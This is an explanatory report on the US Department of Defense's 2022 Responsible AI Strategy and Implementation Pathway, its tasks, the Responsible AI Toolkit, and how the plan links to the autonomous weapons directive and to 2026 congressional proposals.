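# The US Department of Defense Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (2022)

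## What the 2022 document is and where it came from

The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway) is a plan for putting the US Department of Defense's ethical principles on artificial intelligence into practice. It is 47 pages long, as DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon unveils long-awaited plan for implementing ‘responsible AI’*, and contains 64 tasks, or lines of effort, for offices across the department. Representatives from those offices, meeting as the Responsible AI Working Council, wrote it on the orders of Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, who signed it on 21 June 2022. "Responsible AI" is the department's name for its approach to designing, developing, deploying and using AI in line with five principles it adopted in February 2020: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

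The Pathway is an internal plan and has no force as law. It binds the department's components, meaning the organisations inside it: the military services, the combatant commands that run operations, the defense agencies and the Pentagon's own offices. A company that sells AI to the military feels its effects mostly through the terms that a component writes into a contract. Within the department, though, the reach is wide. Hicks had already stated that the principles cover AI "of any scale", in business software as well as in weapons. (The department has also gone by the name Department of War since 2025, and recent documents use both names.)

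### From a strategy to five principles

The plan grew out of the department's 2018 AI strategy. Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary, approved a classified version that June, and the department released an unclassified summary in February 2019, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). Most of the summary concerns speed. The department warned that failure to adopt AI would leave the country with obsolete weapons and weaker alliances. But in one of the strategy's five parts, titled "Leading in military ethics and AI safety", it promised to consult outside experts and then state its principles for AI. It also promised to fund research into AI that has fewer accidents, resists hacking and can explain its outputs.

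Congress had also told the department to develop "appropriate ethical, legal, and other policies" for AI. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's AI work, cited this mandate when it announced the Pathway in *Department’s Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022).

The job of drafting principles went to the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee of outside advisers under Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The Board published its recommendations on 31 October 2019, after 15 months of private deliberation and public meetings (Klare, 2019, *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*). According to the Board's *AI Principles*, it held two public listening sessions at universities and three roundtables, whose participants included AI researchers, retired generals, human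 rights lawyers and arms control activists. It gathered the views of more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments. It also ran a classified session in which participants challenged the draft principles, and a tabletop exercise that tested them on realistic policy scenarios.

The Board could only advise. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted its five principles in February 2020, which according to CDAO made the US military the first in the world to have such principles. The final text, which the department published in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, differs subtly from the Board's.

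| Principle | What the 2020 text requires | How the Board had worded it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. | Made people responsible for "outcomes" as well. |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI. | Called for steps to "avoid" bias that would inadvertently harm people. |
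| Traceable | Relevant personnel understand the technology and how to operate it, with methods, data sources and documentation open to audit. | Expected this understanding of technical experts only. |
| Reliable | Every AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life. | Listed robustness where the final text has effectiveness. |
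| Governable | The department designs AI to do its intended job, to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to allow people to shut it off if it misbehaves. | Singled out "escalatory" behaviour, and provided for automated as well as human shutdown. |

Some of these edits strengthen the principles and others weaken them. The Board wrote that the department "should" do these things, while the final text uses "will", and traceability now extends to everyone with a relevant job. The most significant loss is probably the word "outcomes", because an officer can be accountable for taking due care in deploying a tool without being accountable for what it then does. The law of war still covers accountability for outcomes, but the AI principle no longer mentions it. The department's announcement gave no reasons for the changes.

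Critics complained that nobody could tell what the principles required in practice. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) said the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment" could be read in many ways, and found little detail on how any of the five principles would apply on a battlefield. That seems a fair description of the 2020 text. The Board had anticipated the gap and attached twelve recommendations to its principles, including better training, new testing methods for AI, a senior steering committee and a way of sorting AI uses by risk. Much of this reappears in the Pathway.

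### Hicks's memo of May 2021

The Biden administration kept the principles it inherited. On 26 May 2021, a few months into the job, Hicks reaffirmed them word for word in *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*, a memo from the Department of Defense (2021) to its senior leaders. The memo set six "foundational tenets", or priority areas: governance, warfighter trust, the AI product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, the Responsible AI ecosystem, and the AI workforce.

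It also created the Working Council and gave offices 14 days to name a representative of colonel's rank or the civilian equivalent. The council had to produce a first version of the Pathway within 90 days of the memo and a final one within 150 days, by 23 October 2021. Hicks signed the final version about eight months after that date. In the meantime the department had folded its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office in charge of coordinating the work, into the new CDAO, which may account for some of the delay.

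The memo states each tenet as a sentence of instructions, and the Pathway adds a goal, a short statement of the result the department wants. Several of these goals concern how the military buys and tests equipment, so readers need some vocabulary first.

### The six tenets, and how the Pentagon buys things

Suppose a command wants software that picks out vehicles in drone video. The department has a well-known project of roughly this kind, Maven, which detects and identifies objects in imagery, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) describes. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

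The command begins with a requirement, a formal statement of what it needs and how well the system must perform. Here, that would include how many of the vehicles the software must find, in what weather, and with how many false alarms. Validation is the step at which a higher authority confirms that the need is real and the statement sound. For needs that several services share, Hicks's memo names the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers. The Pathway's goal for the requirements validation tenet is to use this step to match AI capabilities to operational needs while dealing with AI's risks. This is a sensible place to start because testers later measure a system against its requirement, so a system can pass with many false alarms if the requirement sets no limit on them.

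Acquisition covers choosing a supplier, signing a contract, and developing, fielding, maintaining and retiring the product. In a review of federal AI purchases, GAO noted that agencies often get their AI by contracting with companies, and it recorded a concern that a supplier may have trained its model on flawed data. A buyer who first asks about the data after the software arrives has little leverage. The goal of the product and acquisition lifecycle tenet is therefore to consider AI's risks from the start of a project and reduce them along the way, while still developing AI at the pace that national defense strategy requires.

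Test and evaluation comes next. Testing produces data on how a system behaves, and evaluation means judging whether that behaviour is good enough. Defense engineers distinguish verification, which checks that the supplier built what the specification describes, from validation, which here means checking that the product suits its intended use. They also run developmental tests while the design can still change, and operational tests with ordinary troops in realistic conditions.

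This routine works less well for AI. A program that learned to spot vehicles from desert footage may do badly over forest, and every retraining changes the product that the testers approved. So under the warfighter trust tenet, Hicks's memo called for a testing framework that continues into use, with live monitoring, user feedback, and measures of how confident the algorithm is in each result. The Pathway's goal for this tenet is for operators to know the technology well enough to reach "justified confidence" in it, which means relying on the system only where it has proved reliable.

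The other tenets have less to do with procurement. The governance goal is to modernize the department's structures so that it oversees AI continuously and takes account of where and how a component uses it, including by giving developers and users a way to report concerns. The workforce goal is for everyone who works on AI to understand the technology, how engineers develop it and how to apply Responsible AI, to the degree that their job requires. The ecosystem goal is a shared understanding of responsible military AI, which the department would build with universities, companies and other parts of government at home, and with allies abroad.

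### No new law, and no single checkpoint

Merel Ekelhof, who worked on policy in CDAO, explained the Pathway to other militaries in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* in November 2022, mostly by correcting misreadings. One misreading is that the principles are a new body of rules. The Pathway treats them as an addition to existing law, not a replacement for it. The Constitution, Title 10 of the US Code (which governs the armed forces), and the law of war all apply to AI as they do to everything else, so a weapon that the law of war forbids remains forbidden even if its software is traceable.

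Ekelhof also stressed that engineers, lawyers, buyers, testers and commanders each have a part in Responsible AI over the whole life of a system, and that no single review can replace them. People tend to imagine an ethics board that approves or rejects a finished system, a misreading that matters more in practice than the previous one. There is a good case for Ekelhof's view, since a late review cannot repair bad training data. The drawback is that when everyone is responsible, it can be hard to find the person who should have stopped something, so much depends on how clearly the plan assigns its tasks.

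### Does trust speed adoption?

The Pathway's central argument is that ethics makes the military adopt AI faster by building trust, and CDAO's announcement calls Responsible AI "a journey to trust". In rough outline, the argument is that if a component tests a system thoroughly and documents what it can and cannot do, operators with the right training will see how it performs and trust it about as far as it deserves. They will then use it, and commanders will want more of it. The public and allied governments will also have less reason to object. AI will therefore spread through the force sooner, and the United States will keep its edge over its rivals.

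The department probably argued this way because many officers feared that ethical rules would slow them down against adversaries who had none. Ekelhof thought it was also a misreading to see the principles as constraints, and described them in the officers' own terms as "force multipliers".

The document supports the first part of the chain fairly well, because the department can order better testing and training, and does so in many of the 64 tasks. The step from tests to trust is plausible but less certain. People sometimes rely on machines they have seen fail and sometimes ignore ones with excellent records, which is presumably why the Pathway pairs test results with operator training.

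The rest of the Pathway's argument rests mostly on assumptions. It presents no evidence that distrust was what held AI back in 2022, or that operators were leaving good systems unused. Slow contracting, too few specialists and data that offices did not share were at least as plausible as obstacles. The department's January 2026 AI strategy emphasizes obstacles of this sort and mandates the removal of "blockers" to data sharing. Defense One (2026) reports that the strategy's section on Responsible AI promises "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

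The argument also leaves out the time that testing takes. Whether trust saves more time than testing takes up is an empirical question, and the answer surely differs between a scheduling tool and a targeting system. The Defense Innovation Board allowed for this in 2019, when it recommended adopting mature technology quickly in low-risk uses and applying more scrutiny elsewhere. Testing will also sometimes show that a system does not work. Justified confidence in that system is then low, and Responsible AI ought to slow or stop its adoption. The claim that ethics speeds adoption can therefore be true of the department as a whole but not of every system.

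The Pathway also encourages speed by counting the risks of inaction among the risks the department must manage, much as the 2018 strategy had listed the consequences of failing to adopt AI. An official who wants three more months of tests on the vehicle-spotting software must therefore weigh the errors those tests might catch against the harm to troops who go without the software in the meantime. This is reasonable in principle, since delay can also lead to deaths, but the two risks are hard to compare. Testers can estimate an error rate, while the harm from fielding something late is usually a guess about a war that has not happened, and the Pathway provides no common measure.

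## How the plan assigns its 64 tasks and who oversees them

The Pathway gives each line of effort a number, a short description and one or more responsible offices. Some also have a deadline. The number shows the task's place in the plan. For example, 1.2.4, which calls for an inventory of the department's AI, is the fourth task in the second group under the first tenet, governance.

| Tenet | Tasks | Examples |
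|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | Name a Responsible AI lead for each member of the Working Council; compile the AI inventory; two tasks on weapons review |
| Warfighter trust | 10 | Set procedures for switching off a system's functions; monitor systems after fielding |
| AI product and acquisition lifecycle | 9 | Write standard contract language, including terms for remediation when a supplier's AI falls short |
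| Requirements validation | 4 | Bring Responsible AI into the requirements that several services share |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | 12 | Build ties with universities and companies; work with allies on a shared approach |
| AI workforce | 13 | Train staff according to their jobs; recruit and keep people with AI skills |

Governance, the ecosystem and the workforce account for 41 of the 64 tasks, so nearly two thirds of the plan is about building an organisation that can handle AI. The other 23 deal more directly with how the department specifies, buys and tests AI products. That balance made some sense in 2022, since better testing needs trained testers. The number of tasks is a poor guide to importance, though, because all the later testing depends on requirements validation, which has only four.

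The inventory is one of the most basic tasks, because CDAO cannot check on systems it doesn't know about. In a December 2022 interview, Diane Staheli, CDAO's first head of Responsible AI, described collecting data for it with GameChanger, a tool on the department's Advana data platform. Her team was also starting an academic consortium to encourage basic research and give students military problems to work on. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026. GAO defines a use case as a specific scenario in which someone uses AI. The total is a poor measure of risk, since a scheduling aid and a target recognition system would each count as one use case.

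### Who answers to whom

CDAO sets policy, provides guidance and training, and tracks progress on the tasks. The components carry out the tasks and, under the Pathway, must find the people and resources themselves. CDAO officials described this to GAO as a "federated, collaborative approach". The argument for this approach is that a maintenance depot and an intelligence agency use AI so differently that one central office could hardly write detailed rules for both.

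A Responsible AI team within CDAO oversees how components carry out the Pathway, advises the department on technical questions and convenes the components to agree on good practice. This description comes from *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024), a set of slides presented by the team's acting chief and a naval intelligence officer. In February 2024, 20 months after Hicks signed the plan, the team was still building a dashboard to track progress and risk across programmes.

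GAO lists two other parts of CDAO that contribute to the work. The Policy Branch runs "sandboxes", joint exercises with other agencies to compare AI uses with existing policy and find gaps and safety problems. The Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect lessons from the components' experience with Responsible AI tools and share them across the department.

Each member of the Working Council names a Responsible AI lead, who supports the component's other tasks. According to CDAO officials, naming the leads was among the first lines of effort the department completed. The lead is most likely to notice that a project has skipped a step, but works for the component, not for CDAO, and may have to raise the problem with superiors who want the project finished.

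Problems that a component cannot solve go up to the Working Council, then to the CDAO's governing council, and finally to the deputy secretary. If several services found that suppliers would not reveal the data they used to train a model, the services' leads could discuss the problem in the Working Council and draft a common demand. If the services disagreed about how hard to press the suppliers, the governing council could consider the question, and the deputy secretary could settle it for the whole department.

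This route suits slow policy disputes better than an urgent fault in one system, which a commander or programme manager has to deal with immediately. It also depends heavily on its lowest step, where members of colonel's rank can share methods and draft guidance but can rarely commit their service's budget. The Working Council also needs to meet. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) cites GAO's finding that the council stopped meeting from late 2024 to August 2025 and still has no charter.

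### CDAO's rise and demotion

The office at the centre of this arrangement was only a few months old when Hicks signed the Pathway. Its predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, dated from June 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). It sat under the department's chief information officer and coordinated AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. It also had large projects of its own, in areas such as predictive maintenance, disaster relief and troop health.

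In December 2021 Hicks ordered the creation of CDAO as the center's successor and had it report directly to her. She later said the aim was an "empowered" office. A February 2022 memo made the office responsible for strategy and policy on data, analytics and AI, for removing barriers to adoption, and for building digital infrastructure for the components to use.

CDAO therefore both promotes AI and oversees its responsible use. The two jobs fit together well if the Pathway is right that ethics speeds adoption. When they conflict, such as over a promising system with poor test results, the same office has to decide which matters more.

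On 14 August 2025, CDAO stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, who placed it under the under secretary of defense for research and engineering (CDAO, 2025). Feinberg wrote in a memo that the move would bring AI strategy, development and implementation under one official and connect research more closely with use in the field. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the memo gave the under secretary, Emil Michael, 60 days to write a comprehensive AI strategy and three months to recommend changes to CDAO's founding charter. He also had 120 days to propose a future for Advana and the Maven Smart System, two data-sharing systems that CDAO ran.

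CRS calls the change "an effective demotion". It quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint AI Center, as saying that the force takes such a move to mean "This isn't a priority", whatever the intent. Supporters replied that putting the office together with the department's researchers would create a "powerful innovation engine" that could take AI from the laboratory to the battlefield.

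A precedent supports Shanahan's view. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, also once reported to the research under secretary, and senior officials reportedly felt that this "impeded its influence". Congress then required its director to report directly to the secretary. The two offices have different jobs, so the comparison is limited, and a research office may well suit people who build testing tools. But the move seems to weaken oversight. CDAO has to ask powerful military services to spend their own money on its tasks, and it now does so from a lower position. It also has to go through one more official to raise a problem with the deputy secretary.

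### Following "governable" into a contract

The fifth ethical principle, governable, is a good test of whether the tasks make a principle something engineers and buyers can act on. Three tasks cover detecting when a system is not working as intended, shutting it off and getting it repaired.

Task 2.2.2 covers procedures for switching functions off. Operators need written procedures because they have no time during a mission to work out which functions can safely stop and which other systems depend on them. Task 2.2.3 covers monitoring after fielding to detect declines in performance. Task 3.1.1 covers contract language, including remediation clauses that require a supplier to fix shortcomings in its product.

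In the earlier example of software that picks out vehicles in drone video, a unit might move from desert to a snowy forest, where the software begins to label fallen trees as trucks. Monitoring reveals the rise in false alarms. The operator follows the procedure, turns off the automatic labels and keeps the video. The program office then sends the logged errors to the supplier, and the contract requires the supplier to correct the model.

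The three tasks depend on each other. Without monitoring, the operator may not know when to use the switch. If the contract lacks the clause, the unit can turn the labels off but may have to pay again for software that works. Enforcing the clause requires evidence, and a supplier can dispute a fault that the government has no right to investigate, so the department also has to negotiate access to the model and its data before it signs.

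The contract language was slow to arrive. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, written for the first version of its toolkit in 2023, said the office still planned to add an acquisition toolkit with standardized clauses "in the near future". In February 2024, Johnson and Hanna also listed an acquisition version as future work. Until a standard clause exists, each program office has to write its own or do without.

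### How a team uses the Responsible AI Toolkit

The Pathway's best-known product is the Responsible AI Toolkit, a public website that CDAO released on 14 November 2023. CDAO called it a "key deliverable" of the plan in its announcement, *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023). The office drew on earlier worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit and on the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards. The toolkit combines a guide to risk, a long questionnaire called SHIELD and a searchable list of more than 70 tools. Most of the tools are existing open-source software, and CDAO does not endorse them.

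A team starts by choosing its stage of development and the roles of its members. The website then filters the questions, so a data engineer and a lawyer see different ones. For each item, it marks who does the work, who gives final approval, who helps, whom the team must consult and whom it only needs to inform. Someone working alone can take several roles.

SHIELD stands for six steps, which CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* sets out in order. The team behind the vehicle-spotting software might go through them like this:

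1. **Set foundations.** The team identifies the laws, policies and ethical principles that apply, and lists possible harms and opportunities as short "statements of concern". One might be that the model learned from desert footage and may fail over snow.
2. **Hone operationalizations.** The team turns each concern into something measurable, such as the rate of false alarms over snow, and decides what rate is acceptable.
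3. **Improve and innovate.** The team looks for ways to reduce the problem, for example by adding winter footage to the training data.
4. **Evaluate progress.** The team tests the new version against the measures it chose.
5. **Log for traceability.** The team checks that its records are complete and passes on lessons that other projects could use.
6. **Detect via continuous monitoring.** Once the software is in use, the team watches for declining performance.

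The risk guide, DAGR, helps with the first step. It bases risk on how likely a harm is and how serious it would be, and for connected systems it also considers how much each relies on the others. An official could in principle use the same method to rate the harm of fielding a system late, which would partly provide the common measure that the Pathway lacks.

For the third step, CDAO gives an example close to this one, in which a team working on object detection wants to meet the governable principle. The toolkit directs the team to "competence estimation" tools, which help judge whether a system is fit to make a particular decision. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far to trust each result, and out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that differ from the training data, such as images of snow when the training data had none. The software can then warn an operator before anyone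 has counted its mistakes. CDAO acknowledges that these tools, which do not provide an off switch, address only part of the principle.

CDAO also asks teams that buy their AI whether the requirements cover documentation, usage rights and access for auditing the model, and whether they avoid proprietary data formats that would tie the department to one supplier. It asks whether buyer and supplier have agreed on who is responsible and who is accountable if the product goes wrong in use. Task 3.1.1 would settle these matters with standard contract clauses. The questions are weaker than clauses, but buyers at least see them before signing a contract.

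CDAO labels some questions as gates, which a team should deal with before moving to the next stage. A "lite" version contains little besides these gates. The project team often has to fill in the details of a gate, including the test measures and passing thresholds. This is sensible up to a point, since the people who build the vehicle software know better than CDAO what error rate its users can tolerate, but they also have a schedule to keep. CDAO planned a further tool to establish who is accountable for setting and passing gates.

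CDAO describes the toolkit as voluntary and without "any legal or policy authority" of its own. Program managers probably value it mainly for the records it generates, which can support legal and security reviews, including the weapons reviews under Directive 3000.09. The current website, which uses the Department of War name, still presents the toolkit as a self-evaluation resource and a "Minimum Viable Product", an early release that CDAO expects to keep improving.

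CDAO later produced a toolkit for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and by February 2024 it had also developed a version of the original toolkit for NATO. Generative AI needed separate treatment because, under the principles, every AI capability should have "explicit, well-defined uses". A team can test vehicle-spotting software against one job, but staff can use a chatbot for many, such as summarizing reports or drafting contracts, so the team has to decide which uses to allow before it can test any of them.

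### Few deadlines, no separate budget

The Pathway names a responsible office for every task, which is more than the 2020 principles did, but it sets deadlines for few of the 64 tasks. Hicks's 2021 memo had set one for each step. Deadlines don't guarantee that work is finished on time. The Pathway itself came late, and the department issued its next AI strategy in January 2026, nearly three months after the date in Feinberg's memo. But when a deadline is missed, a superior or auditor has a reason to ask what happened, whereas an office can describe a task without one as under way for years.

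The plan also has no dedicated funding, so components must pay for their tasks with money they could spend on equipment or operations. The benefit may go largely to others, as when one service develops a testing method that all of them can use. CDAO has also been short of staff. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that it had filled three of ten authorized Responsible AI posts by February 2026.

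Some tasks require an office only to "explore" whether the department needs something. This caution was defensible in 2022, when many of the methods were immature. Even a year later, while designing the toolkit, CDAO's staff found parts of the ethical principles for which no adequate tool existed, and ordering an office to deploy one would have achieved nothing. But an office can complete such a task by concluding in a memo that no action is needed, and that memo would count as much as a working test system in a tally of completed tasks.

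## How the plan connects to the directive on autonomous weapons

Like some other tasks in the Pathway, task 1.4.1 calls only for exploring whether the department's warfighting systems need a review against the AI ethical principles. Task 1.4.2 calls for adding the principles to Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, and to the package of documents that senior officials receive when they decide whether to approve an autonomous weapon. The principles were in the directive seven months after Hicks signed the Pathway. It is much harder to find out what came of task 1.4.1.

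### Weapons with or without AI

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026), almost ten years before the Pathway. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but it may find and rank potential targets for the operator or steer itself to the selected target.

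These definitions depend on what the operator does, not on how advanced the software is. A gun that fires by fixed rules at any incoming missile can count as autonomous, while a missile that uses sophisticated AI to home in on a ship is semi-autonomous if an officer chose the ship. The Pathway applies to all AI, including software that predicts when a truck engine will fail, but not to weapons without AI.

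The rules that apply to the vehicle-spotting software from the earlier example depend on how it is used. On an unarmed drone, it comes under the Pathway alone, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms (along with cyber capabilities, mines and unguided munitions). If the drone carries a missile and the software marks trucks for an operator who chooses which to hit, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon and both documents apply. If the drone chooses a truck and fires by itself, it is an autonomous weapon and will usually need senior review, meaning approval by top officials. It is still autonomous if an operator sends it to attack any tank of a certain model, because a type of tank is not a "specific target group" and the operator has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense.

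### What the 2023 revision added

Hicks approved a new version of the directive, which took effect on 25 January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, described it as the first major update since 2012. The department's news story, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), said the core of the policy had not changed and attributed the update to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment.

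The passages on AI ethics are new, since the principles did not exist in 2012. The revised directive quotes all five in full. It requires the design, development, deployment and use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the principles and the Pathway. Combatant commanders must follow both when they use such weapons. In line with the Pathway, the services must also build in "robust AI", meaning AI that works in real conditions and resists enemy attempts to fool it.

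The most useful addition may be an instruction that CDAO and the under secretary for research and engineering together formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles and the Pathway. To test whether a missile is "equitable", a tester needs something measurable, such as whether it misidentifies vehicles more often in one region than in another. The Responsible AI Toolkit, released almost ten months later, still left much of this work to project teams. CDAO now reports to the under secretary.

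The directive reproduces the principles but refers to the Pathway only by title, and its glossary cites the Pathway for the definition of robust AI. If the department withdrew the Pathway, the principles would remain in its weapons policy, but the more detailed guidance, including that definition, would lose its official basis.

### How senior review works

A military service might want a drone that searches an area for armored vehicles and attacks them without further orders. The service would first determine whether the weapon needs senior review, and could get advice from the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which includes CDAO. If the weapon needs review, the service must get approval before formal development, which for a major program starts at Milestone B, a decision point in the acquisition process. It must get approval again before fielding, when the weapon becomes available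 for operations. Fielding includes using a prototype in real operations, so calling the drone an experiment would not exempt it from the second review.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
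| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force. | Demonstrations show that the equipment, training and tactics allow this. |
| Control of attacks | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or gets more input from the operator. The design accounts for risks to non-targets. | Trained operators can understand the controls and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. |
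| Failures | The design minimizes their likelihood and consequences. | Safeguards are in place, as is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use. |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions, including enemy action. | Tests have assessed performance in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior. |
| AI principles | Plans exist to ensure consistency with the principles and the Pathway. | The deployment and use of the AI "will be consistent" with both. |
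| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete. | A legal review is complete. |

The check on the principles is the weakest in the right-hand column. Officials need a demonstration for human judgment and test results for reliability, but for the principles they verify a statement about the future, and the directive does not specify what evidence would support it. Other items in the list cover much of what the principles require, such as the means to switch the weapon off. But the list has no separate item for bias, so an official concerned about it can rely only on the general statement.

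Approval of a weapon covers later versions unless they differ substantially from the approved one, for instance in their algorithms, where they will operate, or what they will operate against. A drone approved for desert warfare could therefore need two more approvals before the military uses it in a city.

Four kinds of weapon skip senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
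- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again by selecting only equipment as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

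The second exemption is the easiest to justify, because a ship's crew facing thirty incoming missiles has no time to approve each shot, and the targets are missiles, not people. Exempt weapons still have to meet the rest of the directive, including its requirements on testing, legal review and the AI principles, but no panel of senior officials confirms that they do.

The deputy secretary can also waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for a waiver. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 now requires the department to notify Congress of every waiver.

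Outsiders know almost nothing about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. At a briefing in January 2023, a department official declined to say whether that had changed, saying he could not comment on individual systems. Congress has ordered annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. But as of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed that the United States was developing any. The review may be strict, or too few weapons may have reached it for anyone to judge.

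### What happened to task 1.4.1

There seems to be no public record of a recommendation under task 1.4.1. CDAO may have given advice internally, or officials may have decided that the 2023 revision settled the question.

A gap remains in the oversight of software that recommends targets. For example, a tool in a command post might rank two hundred possible targets overnight, and an officer might approve most of them in a morning. Because a person selects every target, the directive does not require senior review, and if the tool is not part of a weapon system, the directive does not cover it at all. Yet the officer's decisions depend heavily on the software's training data and error rate, which the Department's "traceable" and "reliable" AI principles are meant to address. Those principles apply to the tool, but the toolkit for checking it against them is voluntary.

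The department could reasonably have decided against another review. Legal reviews and testing already examine much of what a new review would, and another approval might delay hundreds of fairly harmless systems to catch a few dangerous ones. If the department did decide this, publishing its reasons would have let Congress judge whether the existing checks cover tools like this one.

### The dispute over "human judgment"

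The directive's central requirement is that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines failure, fielding and target selection, but not this phrase. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Congress has taken up the subject partly because there is no clear definition.

The government defended the wording in a 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, by arguing that "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of a single weapon. The argument is fair, because a single rule would either make a ship's missile defense useless or permit too much for a drone that hunts vehicles near a town.

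The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that human judgment means a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously without a person approving each strike. This is the main point on which critics and the department disagree. Suppose a commander checks that a valley holds only enemy tanks and releases a drone there for two hours. On the department's reading, the commander's choice of place, time and target type can be enough judgment. A critic would answer that a family's truck may enter the valley in the second hour, when nobody is exercising judgment. The government replies, in another white paper from 2018, that automated targeting can strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Whether it does depends on the weapon and the place, so the argument better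 supports asking for test results than leaving the standard vague.

Human Rights Watch called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns about these weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the text with it, warned that the policy could make such weapons easier to develop instead of controlling them. That may be too harsh on the text, since the limits on time and area and the rules on controls give reviewers something definite to check. The secrecy of the senior review is harder to defend. Law also relies on flexible terms, such as "reasonable care", but courts make them more precise by publishing decisions. Senior review produces no public decisions, so after more than a decade an outsider still cannot point to a weapon and say whether its level of human judgment was appropriate.

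### The Senate's text and the coming rewrite

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense authorization bill that would write senior review into law. Liang links Congress's interest to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy. Earlier that year the department had punished the AI company Anthropic for refusing to drop contract terms that barred using its models for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons.

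According to Liang, the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene in or terminate its operation, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. The weapon must give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The department would also keep a repository of failures and near misses, and could not use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The director of operational test and evaluation, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two thirds, would be responsible for ensuring that weapons work in realistic conditions.

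A statute would be harder to set aside than a directive, though its details would matter. The department can rewrite a directive itself, and the January 2026 strategy provides for a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill that Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in the U.S. Senate two days earlier. That bill restates the five principles as legal duties without naming them, but replaces the duty to minimize unintended bias with a duty to ensure accuracy. The two overlap, but a system can be accurate on average and still fail badly for one group of people. The bill's review checklists also leave out the directive's item on the principles and the Pathway.

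The bill would have the under secretary for research and engineering carry out both reviews, consulting the vice chairman only before fielding, and would give the under secretary for policy no formal role. An official whose job is to advance new technology would then largely decide whether it is ready. Liang describes the committee's version as codifying the existing process, so that version may not include this change. The bill improves on the directive by making each approval expire after three years. But its exceptions are broader than the directive's, because they would free weapons from the restated principles as well as the review. One exception covers weapons without continuous human monitoring, if the secretary finds them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objects within 30 days.

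The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, would require the department to update its own policy and leaves it more discretion than the Senate version. The two chambers had apparently not settled the matter by autumn, since the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), dated 6 October, was still addressed to both armed services committees. There is no public sign that the Senate provisions had become law by early December.

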